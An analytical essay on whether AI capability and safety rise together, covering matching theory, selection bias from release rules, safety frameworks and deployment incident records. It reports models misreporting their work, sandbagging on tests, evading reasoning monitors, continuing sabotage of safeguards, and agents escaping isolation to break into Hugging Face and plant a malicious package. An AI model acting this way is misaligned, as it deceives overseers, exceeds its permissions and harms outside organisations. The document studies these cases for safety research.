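Shimer and Smith study a market of this sort, where people meet at random and can't leave a partner for someone better. They find that ordinary complementarity no longer guarantees positive sorting. In one of their examples, partners of strengths x and y produce (x + y)². With strengths of 1 and 2, a weak pair produces 4, a mixed pair 9 and a strong pair 16. The weak and strong pairs together produce 20, while two mixed pairs produce 18, so strengths are complements. But over a full range of strengths, matching in this example is not at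 all assortative.

This happens because a strong person who turns down a partner gives up more output while waiting than a weak person does, so the strong person needs a proportionally larger gain to justify holding out. In the example, replacing a weak partner with a strong one raises a strong person's joint output by 78% (from 9 to 16) and a weak person's by 125% (from 4 to 9). The strong person therefore has less reason to be choosy, even though their absolute gain is larger (7 versus 5).

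A production function is log-supermodular if the proportional gain from a better partner is greater for strong people. With two types, the output of a strong pair times the output of a weak pair must exceed the square of a mixed pair's output. Here 16 × 4 is 64, which is less than 81, so the condition fails. Shimer and Smith's conditions for guaranteed positive sorting imply log-supermodularity.

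Eeckhout and Kircher (2010), in *Sorting and Decentralized Price Competition*, consider a market in which sellers post prices and buyers see what each seller offers before choosing one to approach, though several buyers may choose the same seller. For many common models of how buyers and sellers meet, positive sorting is guaranteed if the square root of output is supermodular, a condition stronger than Becker's but weaker than log-supermodularity.

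Without complementarity, sorting in their model is negative. Strong buyers lose the most if they fail to trade, so they pay extra to go where few others are competing. Weak sellers are the most willing to accept having few buyers, because they lose the least if nobody comes. In a labour market, excellent candidates would accept jobs at unremarkable firms to be sure of getting one.

We can compare these results by how much a strong pair must produce for positive sorting if a weak pair produces 2 and a mixed pair produces 3, as in the first example.

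| Market | A strong pair must produce more than |
|---|---|
| No frictions (Becker) | 4 |
| People see offers before applying (Eeckhout and Kircher) | 4.20 |
| Random meetings, no replacement (Shimer and Smith) | 4.50 |
| Random meetings with replacement (Bartolucci and Monzón) | 3.43 |

The first three figures come from applying each theory's general condition to these two types. The third is only a minimum, because Shimer and Smith require more than log-supermodularity. For particular mixes of strong and weak people, less complementarity may be enough. The last figure depends on the meeting, separation and discount rates in the example.

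Any value above 4 means complements. If a market works as Eeckhout and Kircher or Shimer and Smith describe, positive sorting is stronger evidence of complementarity than it would be without frictions, but if people meet at random and regularly replace their partners, it is hardly evidence. An analyst therefore has to know how people find and leave partners before inferring anything from who is matched with whom.

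### Payoffs that partners can't share

So far, partners could compensate each other with money, but some benefits of a partnership, such as prestige or the pleasure of working with someone, are hard to transfer. Smith (2006), in *The Marriage Model with Search Frictions*, notes that when payoffs aren't transferable and there are no frictions, positive sorting occurs even without complementarity, as long as everyone prefers stronger partners. Weaker people can't pay to make up for being weak, so the strongest choose each other, then the next strongest do, and so on.

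Strong can pair with strong without complementarity even when search is costly. Chade (2001), in *Two-sided search and perfect segregation with fixed search costs*, studies a market where each person's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own strength and a part that depends on their partner's. Everyone pays a fixed cost for each period of searching. People divide into groups by strength and pair only within their own group.

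Suppose strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each person's payoff is their partner's strength, and each search reduces that payoff by 0.02. The strongest people will accept a partner of strength a once the expected gain from another search, (1 − a)²/2, falls to 0.02, which happens at a = 0.8. Everyone above 0.8 faces the same choice and sets the same standard, so they pair only with each other. People just below 0.8 face the same problem, except that the strongest partners available to them have strength 0.8. The market therefore splits into five groups, each 0.2 wide. Pairing within a group is random, but the correlation between partners' strengths across the whole market is 0.96.

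Adding a term for one's own strength would change nothing, because it raises the payoff from every partner equally. A correlation close to 1 is therefore compatible with no interaction. But this result requires a fixed search cost. Smith shows that if the cost is instead the value of lost time, a preference for stronger partners no longer guarantees positive sorting, and log-supermodular payoffs are again needed.

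### What wages can show

Eeckhout and Kircher (2011) argue in *Identifying Sorting* that it is virtually impossible to tell from wages alone whether sorting is positive or negative. A worker earns most at the firm that suits them best, and less at weaker or stronger firms. Stronger firms pay that worker less because they give up the chance to hire someone better suited to them, so high wages don't identify the strong firms.

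An example with two firms shows the problem. The table gives each worker's output at each firm, and then firm B's output if some advantage, such as better equipment, added 4 to its output whichever worker it hired.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm B with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong worker | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Weak worker | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A strong worker adds 3 more than a weak one at firm A, but only 1 more at firm B. Firm A will therefore hire the strong worker, whether or not B has an advantage that adds 4 to its output with either worker. Sorting is positive without that advantage, because A is then the stronger firm, and negative with it, because B is. Wages can be the same in both cases, since B gets the extra 4 from either worker and so has no reason to pay more.

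Eeckhout and Kircher think wages can show how much the match matters, but not in which direction. The difference between a worker's highest and lowest wages reflects the cost of searching. If workers accept only a narrow range of firms even though searching is expensive, a bad match must reduce output a lot. Profit data would also reveal the direction, because wages and profits together give the output of each pair. But companies usually report profits only for the whole firm, so it is hard to work out what any one job contributes.

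### Researchers and laboratories

To apply this theory to AI, we have to decide who the partners are. We could treat a developer's capability team and its safety team as the partners, and assume that a model inherits the strengths of both. The correlation between partners would then carry over to the models' scores, apart from measurement error. But managers usually put the teams inside a company together, so the teams don't find each other in a market.

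Researchers and laboratories are a more natural choice of partners. Strong capability researchers and strong safety researchers might both end up at strong laboratories, and so work on the same models. If each group's strength correlates with the laboratory's strength at 0.14, and nothing else links the two groups, the strengths of a capability researcher and a safety researcher at the same laboratory would correlate at only 0.14², or about 0.02.

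Models are the work of many people, however, and individual differences average out in large teams. If a pair of individuals correlates at q, the averages of two teams with n people each correlate at

nq / (1 + (n − 1)q)

With q at 0.02, the correlation between teams is 0.17 for teams of 10 and 0.51 for teams of 50. Weak sorting of individuals could therefore make team strengths substantially correlated. The calculation simplifies by assuming that a laboratory fills each post independently and that a model reflects its teams' average strength. In the earlier model of a developer's choices, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies complementarity of k = 0.33 if returns are uncorrelated, but only about 0.06 if they correlate at 0.51.

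AI researchers and laboratories meet some of Bartolucci and Monzón's conditions. Researchers can search for a new job while employed, and laboratories can replace staff. Bartolucci and Monzón cite research finding that, in the wider economy, at least half of new hires come directly from another job. It's also plausible that a weaker researcher gains more from a strong laboratory's computing power and colleagues than the researcher contributes.

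Random meetings are a less convincing assumption, because a well-known researcher will have heard of nearly all of the few dozen companies that train large models. This market resembles Eeckhout and Kircher's, where people choose whom to approach and positive sorting requires complementarity. If laboratories match rivals' offers, the effect would be weaker still. Search frictions seem more likely to matter for junior researchers, who are harder for employers to judge and may have to take the first good offer they receive.

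Researchers may also choose employers for their values, which can produce sorting without frictions or complementarity. A researcher who cares about safety may accept less money to work at a laboratory that takes it seriously. Chade and colleagues observe that work on matching with frictions assumes people agree about who the best partners are, but researchers with different values disagree about which laboratories are best.

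Sorting by values can make capability and safety correlate positively or negatively. The correlation will be positive if safety researchers prefer the most capable laboratories, perhaps to influence the most powerful models. It will be negative if they avoid those laboratories because they don't want to speed up capability research. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 after publicly disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. Both companies were among the most capable, so a move like this changes which of them has the stronger safety team but has little effect on the difference in safety between more and less capable laboratories.

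No study appears to have tested whether frictions sort AI researchers in this way. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists only two works that cite *Frictions Lead to Sorting*, one on identifying sorting in practice and one on teamwork in professional tennis. Other research could bear on the question without citing that paper. A convincing test would need career histories for many researchers and a measure of how good they were before they moved.

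Data on researchers' moves between laboratories could help separate the explanations. If frictions explain the pairing, researchers should tend to move from weaker laboratories to stronger ones, and the best researchers should move up fastest. If values explain it, many moves should be between laboratories of similar strength, or even to weaker ones, and should follow changes in a company's safety policies. Complementarity would also draw strong safety researchers to strong laboratories, so it might produce much the same moves as frictions. Telling those two apart would require comparing how much the same safety researcher achieved at a more capable laboratory and at a less capable one.

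## How do release, safeguard and reporting decisions bias the correlation?

The correlations reported so far come from models that companies chose to release and someone chose to test. Those choices can create a correlation among public models even if capability and safety are unrelated across all the models companies train. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. For example, if a college admits students who are strong in either academic work or sport, its athletes will tend to have worse grades than its other students, even if the two talents are unrelated among applicants.

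### Three release rules

Suppose companies train a large number of models whose capability c and safety s are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Companies might release a model whenever its total score, c + s, is above average. To find the correlation among the released models, define

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

These are also independent, with a variance of 1. The rule keeps only the models with a positive u. That cuts the variance of u to 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, and leaves the variance of v at 1. Among the released models,

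covariance of c and s = (0.363 − 1)/2 = −0.318

variance of c = variance of s = (0.363 + 1)/2 = 0.682

The correlation is therefore −0.318/0.682, or −0.47. Under this rule, a model that scores low on either capability or safety reaches the public only if it scores unusually high on the other.

If companies instead set separate minimum levels for capability and safety, the correlation stays at zero, because a model's score on one property doesn't affect whether it passes the minimum for the other.

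Companies might also release a model only when its safety exceeds its capability on these standardised scales. This rule keeps the models with a negative v, and the same calculation gives a correlation of +0.47. The correlation is positive because a highly capable model is released only if its safety score is even higher, while a weak model can be released with poor safety.

The same rules also distort a correlation that exists before release. Here the separate minimums are set at the average for each property.

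| Correlation among all trained models | Released if total is above average | Released if each is above average | Released if safety exceeds capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.67 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

An observed correlation of just under 0.2 could come from a true correlation of 0.6 or −0.3, depending on how companies decide what to release.

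The bias depends on how many models companies hold back. If they release the 90% of models with the highest totals, the correlation is only −0.17, but if they release the top 10%, it is −0.71. The bias also depends on how much weight companies give to capability and safety. If they release the better half of their models, counting capability three times as much as safety, the correlation is −0.30.

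### Safety frameworks as release rules

The largest developers have published frameworks specifying which protections a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High-level model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical-level model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

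A release rule that requires safety only above a capability threshold is a stepped version of the rule that safety must exceed capability. Suppose a company releases every model of below-average capability, and releases the others only if their safety is above average. If capability and safety are independent across all models, their correlation among released models is 0.30. It falls to 0.13 if only the most capable sixth of models must meet the safety requirement.

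A company can also meet the requirement by improving an unsafe model instead of withholding it. If it raises the safety of each capable but unsafe model just to the average and releases everything, the correlation is 0.19. The data then include every model, and the more capable ones really are safer, but because the company's policy required more work on them. That work may have been harder than what a weaker model would have needed.

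OpenAI's recent releases fit the step rule fairly well. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which describes the new model as OpenAI's first release at the High level for AI self-improvement and the model's safeguards as the strongest yet.

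The framework depends on measured capability, but measurements can disagree. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High biological level, while outside testers at Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. If so, a company could apply weaker protections than the model's real capability requires.

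The rule also ties safeguards to specific dangers. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, cybersecurity was the only category in which crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. Crossing the biological threshold triggered security controls and protections against misuse. Such a framework could make capable models much better at blocking requests for help with weapons without making them any more honest. Capability might then correlate positively with scores on a benchmark that tests whether models block these requests, but not with scores on an honesty benchmark.

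### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a strict rule. The original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If Anthropic had followed this perfectly, capable models without adequate safeguards would have been missing from the public data, and some would never have existed.

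Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Version 3.3, the latest listed on its policy page in the summer of 2026, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

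Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by someone who pushed for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In 2025, OpenAI likewise said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to the headline of *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

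These changes make trends in the correlation harder to interpret. If more of Anthropic's capable models now reach the public with imperfect safeguards, the correlation between capability and measured safety could fall after February 2026 even if safety is as hard to produce as before. An analyst who pooled models from before and after the change would be mixing two release rules.

Commercial pressure encourages developers to release models with a high combined score for capability and safety. Buyers may accept an erratic model that does remarkable work or a modest one that is dependable, but they have little use for a model that is neither capable nor dependable. Redwood Research describes developers as trading usefulness against safety with a limited budget for safety, and refusing to deploy a model is one of the options that uses up the most of that budget.

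Most companies face both pressures. If a released model's safety s must exceed its capability c, and the sum of the two must be above average, then s must be greater than both c and −c. For every released model with capability c, there is an equally likely one with the same safety and capability −c, so the correlation is exactly zero. Selection can therefore withhold three quarters of the models without changing the correlation.

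### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did badly in internal tests. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment and of "scope authorization", which check whether it asks permission before going further with a task. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done.

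Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. The article describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. That sounds like substitutes in production, since the persistence that helps a model finish a hard task can also lead it to exceed its limits. Jain told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". This is one executive's account of one model, and the press reports give no scores, but once the company withholds the model, datasets of public models can't include even this limited evidence of a tradeoff.

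Removing a single model of this kind can change a correlation considerably. Here are five invented models from one developer, in order of release.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The correlation across all five is 0.4. If the developer withholds model 4, the correlation among the remaining four is 0.98.

OpenAI's next steps make the gap in the public record harder to notice. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that,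 by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. In the documentation that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Anyone comparing the two public models would therefore see capability rise while alignment stayed about level, and would miss the model between them, which did worse on alignment. Even the level result may overstate the newer model's alignment, because OpenAI found that that model showed more signs of recognising tests.

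The public data include other models from the same generation. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October 2026 system card (a developer's report on its safety tests) for GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing these two models would hold several common causes fixed, but it would leave out the model that OpenAI judged too unsafe to release.

It isn't clear which release rule OpenAI applied. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a minimum level of safety, which creates no correlation by itself if the minimum is the same for every model. But the reports also stress that the model was worse than its predecessor. Suppose a company makes each model more capable than the last and releases it only if it is at least as safe as the last one released. Safety will then rise with every release, and the rank correlation will be 1, even if each candidate's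 safety is random. GPT-6.2 Astra's poorer reporting of obstacles indicates that OpenAI doesn't apply such a rule to every measure.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Unlike a cancelled model, a model delayed for fixes still enters the dataset, but with a later release date and a better safety score than it would have had. The extra months of work then look like part of the field's ordinary progress.

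### One model with different safeguards

Safety also depends on safeguards, such as filters and access limits, that a company can change without retraining the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards. They should score the same on capability tests that the safeguards don't interfere with, but they can score differently on safety tests that use dangerous requests.

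The sign of a correlation can depend on which version of a model an analyst tests. Suppose three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3. The first two score 60 and 70 on safety, and the third scores 90 with its filters on and 40 with them off. The correlation is 0.98 with the third model's filters on and −0.65 with them off.

Access rules often determine which version outsiders can test. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. It also limited GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work, to selected partners at first. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that, without the safety prompts OpenAI adds in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time on a test that tempts models to exceed them, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is also more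 capable, so the result counts in favour of complementarity, or at least against a strict tradeoff, but a survey of publicly available models would miss it.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results from both before and after they add protections to a model. The first set shows how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed its protections or stole it, and the second shows whether the protections work. A weak model may look safe only because it knows little, in which case its results don't show whether its protections would hold on a stronger successor.

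To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safety training, so they used harmless chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark to estimate dangerous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
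|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The two OpenAI models had about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o was at least three times as likely to comply. Including GPT-4o makes the more knowledgeable models look more dangerous on average, while the other models alone show little relationship between knowledge and compliance. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept, but it shows how much safety can vary between models of similar capability.

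If safety training counts as a mitigation, turning off a model's filters is not enough to obtain pre-mitigation results, because the model may still refuse requests. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra and Sol, for example, removed the filters but not the effects of training. To learn whether capability makes safety training more effective, researchers should compare each model before and after that training, with the filters off both times, whereas a customer mostly cares about results for the finished product.

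### Which results companies publish

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had reported and found that most gave results from either before or after mitigation, but not both. OpenAI gave both for o1. Anthropic reported the dangerous capabilities of versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, but not those of the finished models. Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but gave few details. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

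Combining safety scores measured before mitigation with scores measured afterwards can create a correlation in either direction. Suppose four models, from weakest to strongest, score 80, 70, 60 and 50 on safety before mitigation, and 90, 92, 94 and 96 afterwards. If developers publish the pre-mitigation scores for the two weaker models and the post-mitigation scores for the two stronger ones, the published scores are 80, 70, 94 and 96, which makes capability look very good for safety. If they do the reverse, the scores are 90, 92, 60 and 50, which makes capability look bad for safety.

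Developers also choose which tests to report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers far more than the reports from 2024 did. Its contents include jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, resistance to monitoring and evaluations by outsiders. If developers of the strongest models publish detailed results and others publish almost nothing, a dataset built from company reports will contain little data on weaker models. The missing results could be bad, or the companies may never have run the tests.

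A company that discloses unwelcome results can score worse on safety than one that publishes only its successes. As thezvi notes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It also acknowledged finding regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusting the models' refusals in response. These disclosures are evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply hide unwelcome results.

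A new test can favour a new model because of why the company created it. One example is the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, on which Astra did far better than Sol. If a company designs a test around a known failure of an earlier model, the next model will tend to do better on it even if both are equally safe in general, because models have different weaknesses and the test targets those of the older one. The improvement may still be real and valuable, but it is a poor estimate of the improvement in overall safety. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it had built after training and how a related test was connected to the Hugging Face incident. It also cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

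Companies can also raise their published safety scores by testing several variants of a model privately and publishing only the best result. If ten variants are equally safe and their scores differ only through random error, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. Suppose half of all developers are large, make highly capable models and test ten variants each, while the rest are small, make weaker models and test one. Even if every model is equally safe, capability and published safety will correlate at 0.68. If safety varies between models with a standard deviation twice that of the random error, but is unrelated to developer size, the correlation is still 0.34.

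Choosing the variant with the best safety score favors variants that got lucky errors on the test, but it also makes the released model safer if the variants really differ in safety. Repeating the test on the chosen variant would separate the two effects, since only a real difference would recur.

### Grades for whole companies

Some assessments grade companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers on practices such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. These grades can help someone decide which company to trust, but they don't measure the safety of each model. A company can have excellent procedures and still train a model that deceives its users, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. In that case the grade should go up because the company found the problem and acted on it.

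An analyst who assigns a company's grade to all its models also can't learn anything about the relationship within that company, because its weakest and strongest models get the same grade. Counting each model separately makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose eight companies have five models each, and the correlation between capability and grade is 0.6. If the 40 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77. With only eight independent grades, it runs from about −0.18 to 0.92. Company grades may also reflect money and staff, which affect both capability and safety, and a grade that rewards publication partly measures how much a company has the resources to document.

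### Records of unreleased models and tests fixed in advance

The most direct remedy for selection on release would be a record of every model that a developer seriously considered releasing. Developers save too many intermediate versions during training to record them all, so a practical rule would be to create an entry when a model begins the company's pre-release tests. The entry would give the model's capability and safety scores, the safeguards in place for each test, the release decision and the reason for it. An analyst could then add GPT-6.1 Astra to the data and see how much the correlation changed.

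Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they enrol patients, so that a trial stays on record even if its result is disappointing. Even a count of withheld AI models would help, because a low count would limit how large the bias could be.

Companies may resist publishing full records because scores for an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what they are working on, and an account of a failure could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Giving the records confidentially to an independent body would avoid some of these risks. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government security institutes access to models before mitigation, under strict security. The same institutes could hold the records of withheld models and publish only the combined statistics. Anthropic's current risk reports would not be a substitute, because Anthropic says they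 cover its deployed models.

Developers could reduce selective reporting by naming their safety tests and scoring methods before they train a model, then publishing every result. They should also fix the number of variants and state whether each test will run with safeguards on or off. Developers may train models to pass the named tests, so an outside body could keep the actual questions secret and change them regularly. A fixed list also wouldn't cover new kinds of failure. Developers could still add tests after an incident, as OpenAI did, provided they labelled the tests as additions and ran them on several older models and the newest one.

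## What do incidents and usage records from deployment show?

Even tests that developers specify in advance and report in full cover only the situations their designers thought of. Records from deployment show what models do when people give them real work. Some are reports of incidents in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised. Others come from developers who sample conversations and measure how often their models misbehave. Researchers can turn either kind of record into a rate if they know the number of users, tasks or hours of work it covers.

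These records are attractive partly because models have less reason to suspect a test. Sheahan (2026) also argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures arise only when models meet the full range of real use. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview supports this. In February 2026, a team spent 24 hours testing an early version for misalignment before staff could use it as an agent in their coding tools. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, these tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which the company found only by monitoring internal use. The worst failures were rare, and the automated tests couldn't easily imitate the very long sessions where the company was most worried about them.

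### More work for more capable models

People give their hardest work to the models they trust to do it. A capable model therefore gets longer tasks and wider permissions than a weak one, and has more chances to do harm. If model B is twice as safe as model A on both short and long tasks, but half of B's tasks are long compared with 1% of A's, B could still cause more incidents per task.

| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | Short tasks | Long tasks | Share of tasks that are long | All tasks |
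|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.99 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25.25 |

B's overall rate is nearly 13 times A's, even though B is safer on both kinds of task. If A had done B's mix of tasks, its rate would have been 50.5. If people also give B ten times as many tasks, B will cause about 127 times as many incidents as A.

An analyst who knew the incident rate for each kind of task could compare the models on the same mix of tasks. Dividing incidents by actions instead of tasks may also help. If a short task takes 2 actions and a long one takes 200, A causes 0.5 incidents per 100,000 actions and B causes 0.25, on any mix of tasks. But this works only because risk in the example is proportional to the number of actions. In practice, an action taken with an administrator's password can do far more damage than one taken in an empty folder.

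The rate of harmful attempts per action is a measure of propensity. Total risk depends on more than that:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Greater capability can raise the other three factors while the chance of a harmful attempt falls. Anthropic thinks this happened with Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time, which Anthropic said "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. It adds that capable models often work in ways users find hard to follow, and that users have less incentive to watch a model that works well on its own. Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it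 less.

So Mythos Preview is evidence that capability and safety rise together if the analyst measures safety by propensity, but that safety falls as capability rises if the analyst measures it by total risk. The claim about propensity also has exceptions. In one external test, evaluators gave models a history in which the models had already begun to sabotage their own safeguards, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

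### Failures that never reach the record

An unsafe model can have a clean record because people stop using it. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a long-running model after several incidents, so the model could cause no more incidents there during the pause. People who keep using an unreliable model may also avoid giving it important tasks.

Developers also block some of the riskiest uses. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. Filters and other safeguards affect the record too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it reported that safeguards closed a gap between that model and another in practice, and a record of the finished products would not reveal such a gap.

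Capable models' failures may also be harder to notice. Suppose a weak model fails in 10 of every 100,000 tasks and reviewers catch 8 of the failures, while a capable model fails in 15 and reviewers catch 6. The capable model will then look safer in the record. In its 24-hour test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed, and that its competence made these inventions harder to detect, though not impossible.

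Public lists of incidents depend on what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. The catalogue includes 13 cases from Mythos Preview and only one from Opus 4.6. Used as safety scores, these counts would make Mythos Preview look much worse than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic found it less prone to unwanted actions. The catalogue doesn't record how much people used each model, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

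Some databases also count events that aren't failures in use. For example, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, covers Anthropic's disclosure that it would not release an internal model.

### Hugging Face and the Claude evaluations

The best-documented incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, but the agents reached real systems. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an internal software repository as a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed on the board,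 93% were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give several possible denominators for the share of agents that joined the attack. About 700 agents joined, which is at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, but 58% of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined. The two higher percentages describe agents that had already found the board, most of which had started looking for ways to cheat.

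The 700 agents also influenced each other by passing on exploits, assigning work and recruiting newcomers, so their choices were not 700 independent observations of how such models behave. The attack is closer to a single event for the purpose of estimating how often a model would do this in general.

The incident also does not isolate the effect of capability. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, and found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training that rewarded such attempts is therefore a plausible cause, however much capability contributed.

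OpenAI was also slow to recognise what was happening. An agent left the first note on the repository on 12 May, an internal team saw message-board activity in late May, and the security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Because of this delay, a record compiled in June would have made these agents look much safer than they were.

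Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause, a configuration error. An evaluation partner had built exercises in which Claude was to attack a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the error left the internet open. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth from January. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

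Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That is 4.3 runs per 100,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower. Both rates describe the same behaviour, but the larger total includes many transcripts in which a model had no comparable opportunity. Both totals pool several models, so neither gives a rate for each level of capability.

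In these runs, an internal model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, while Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. But when Anthropic reran the internal model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. Someone comparing only the two original runs would have attributed the difference to the models, when it was at least partly luck.

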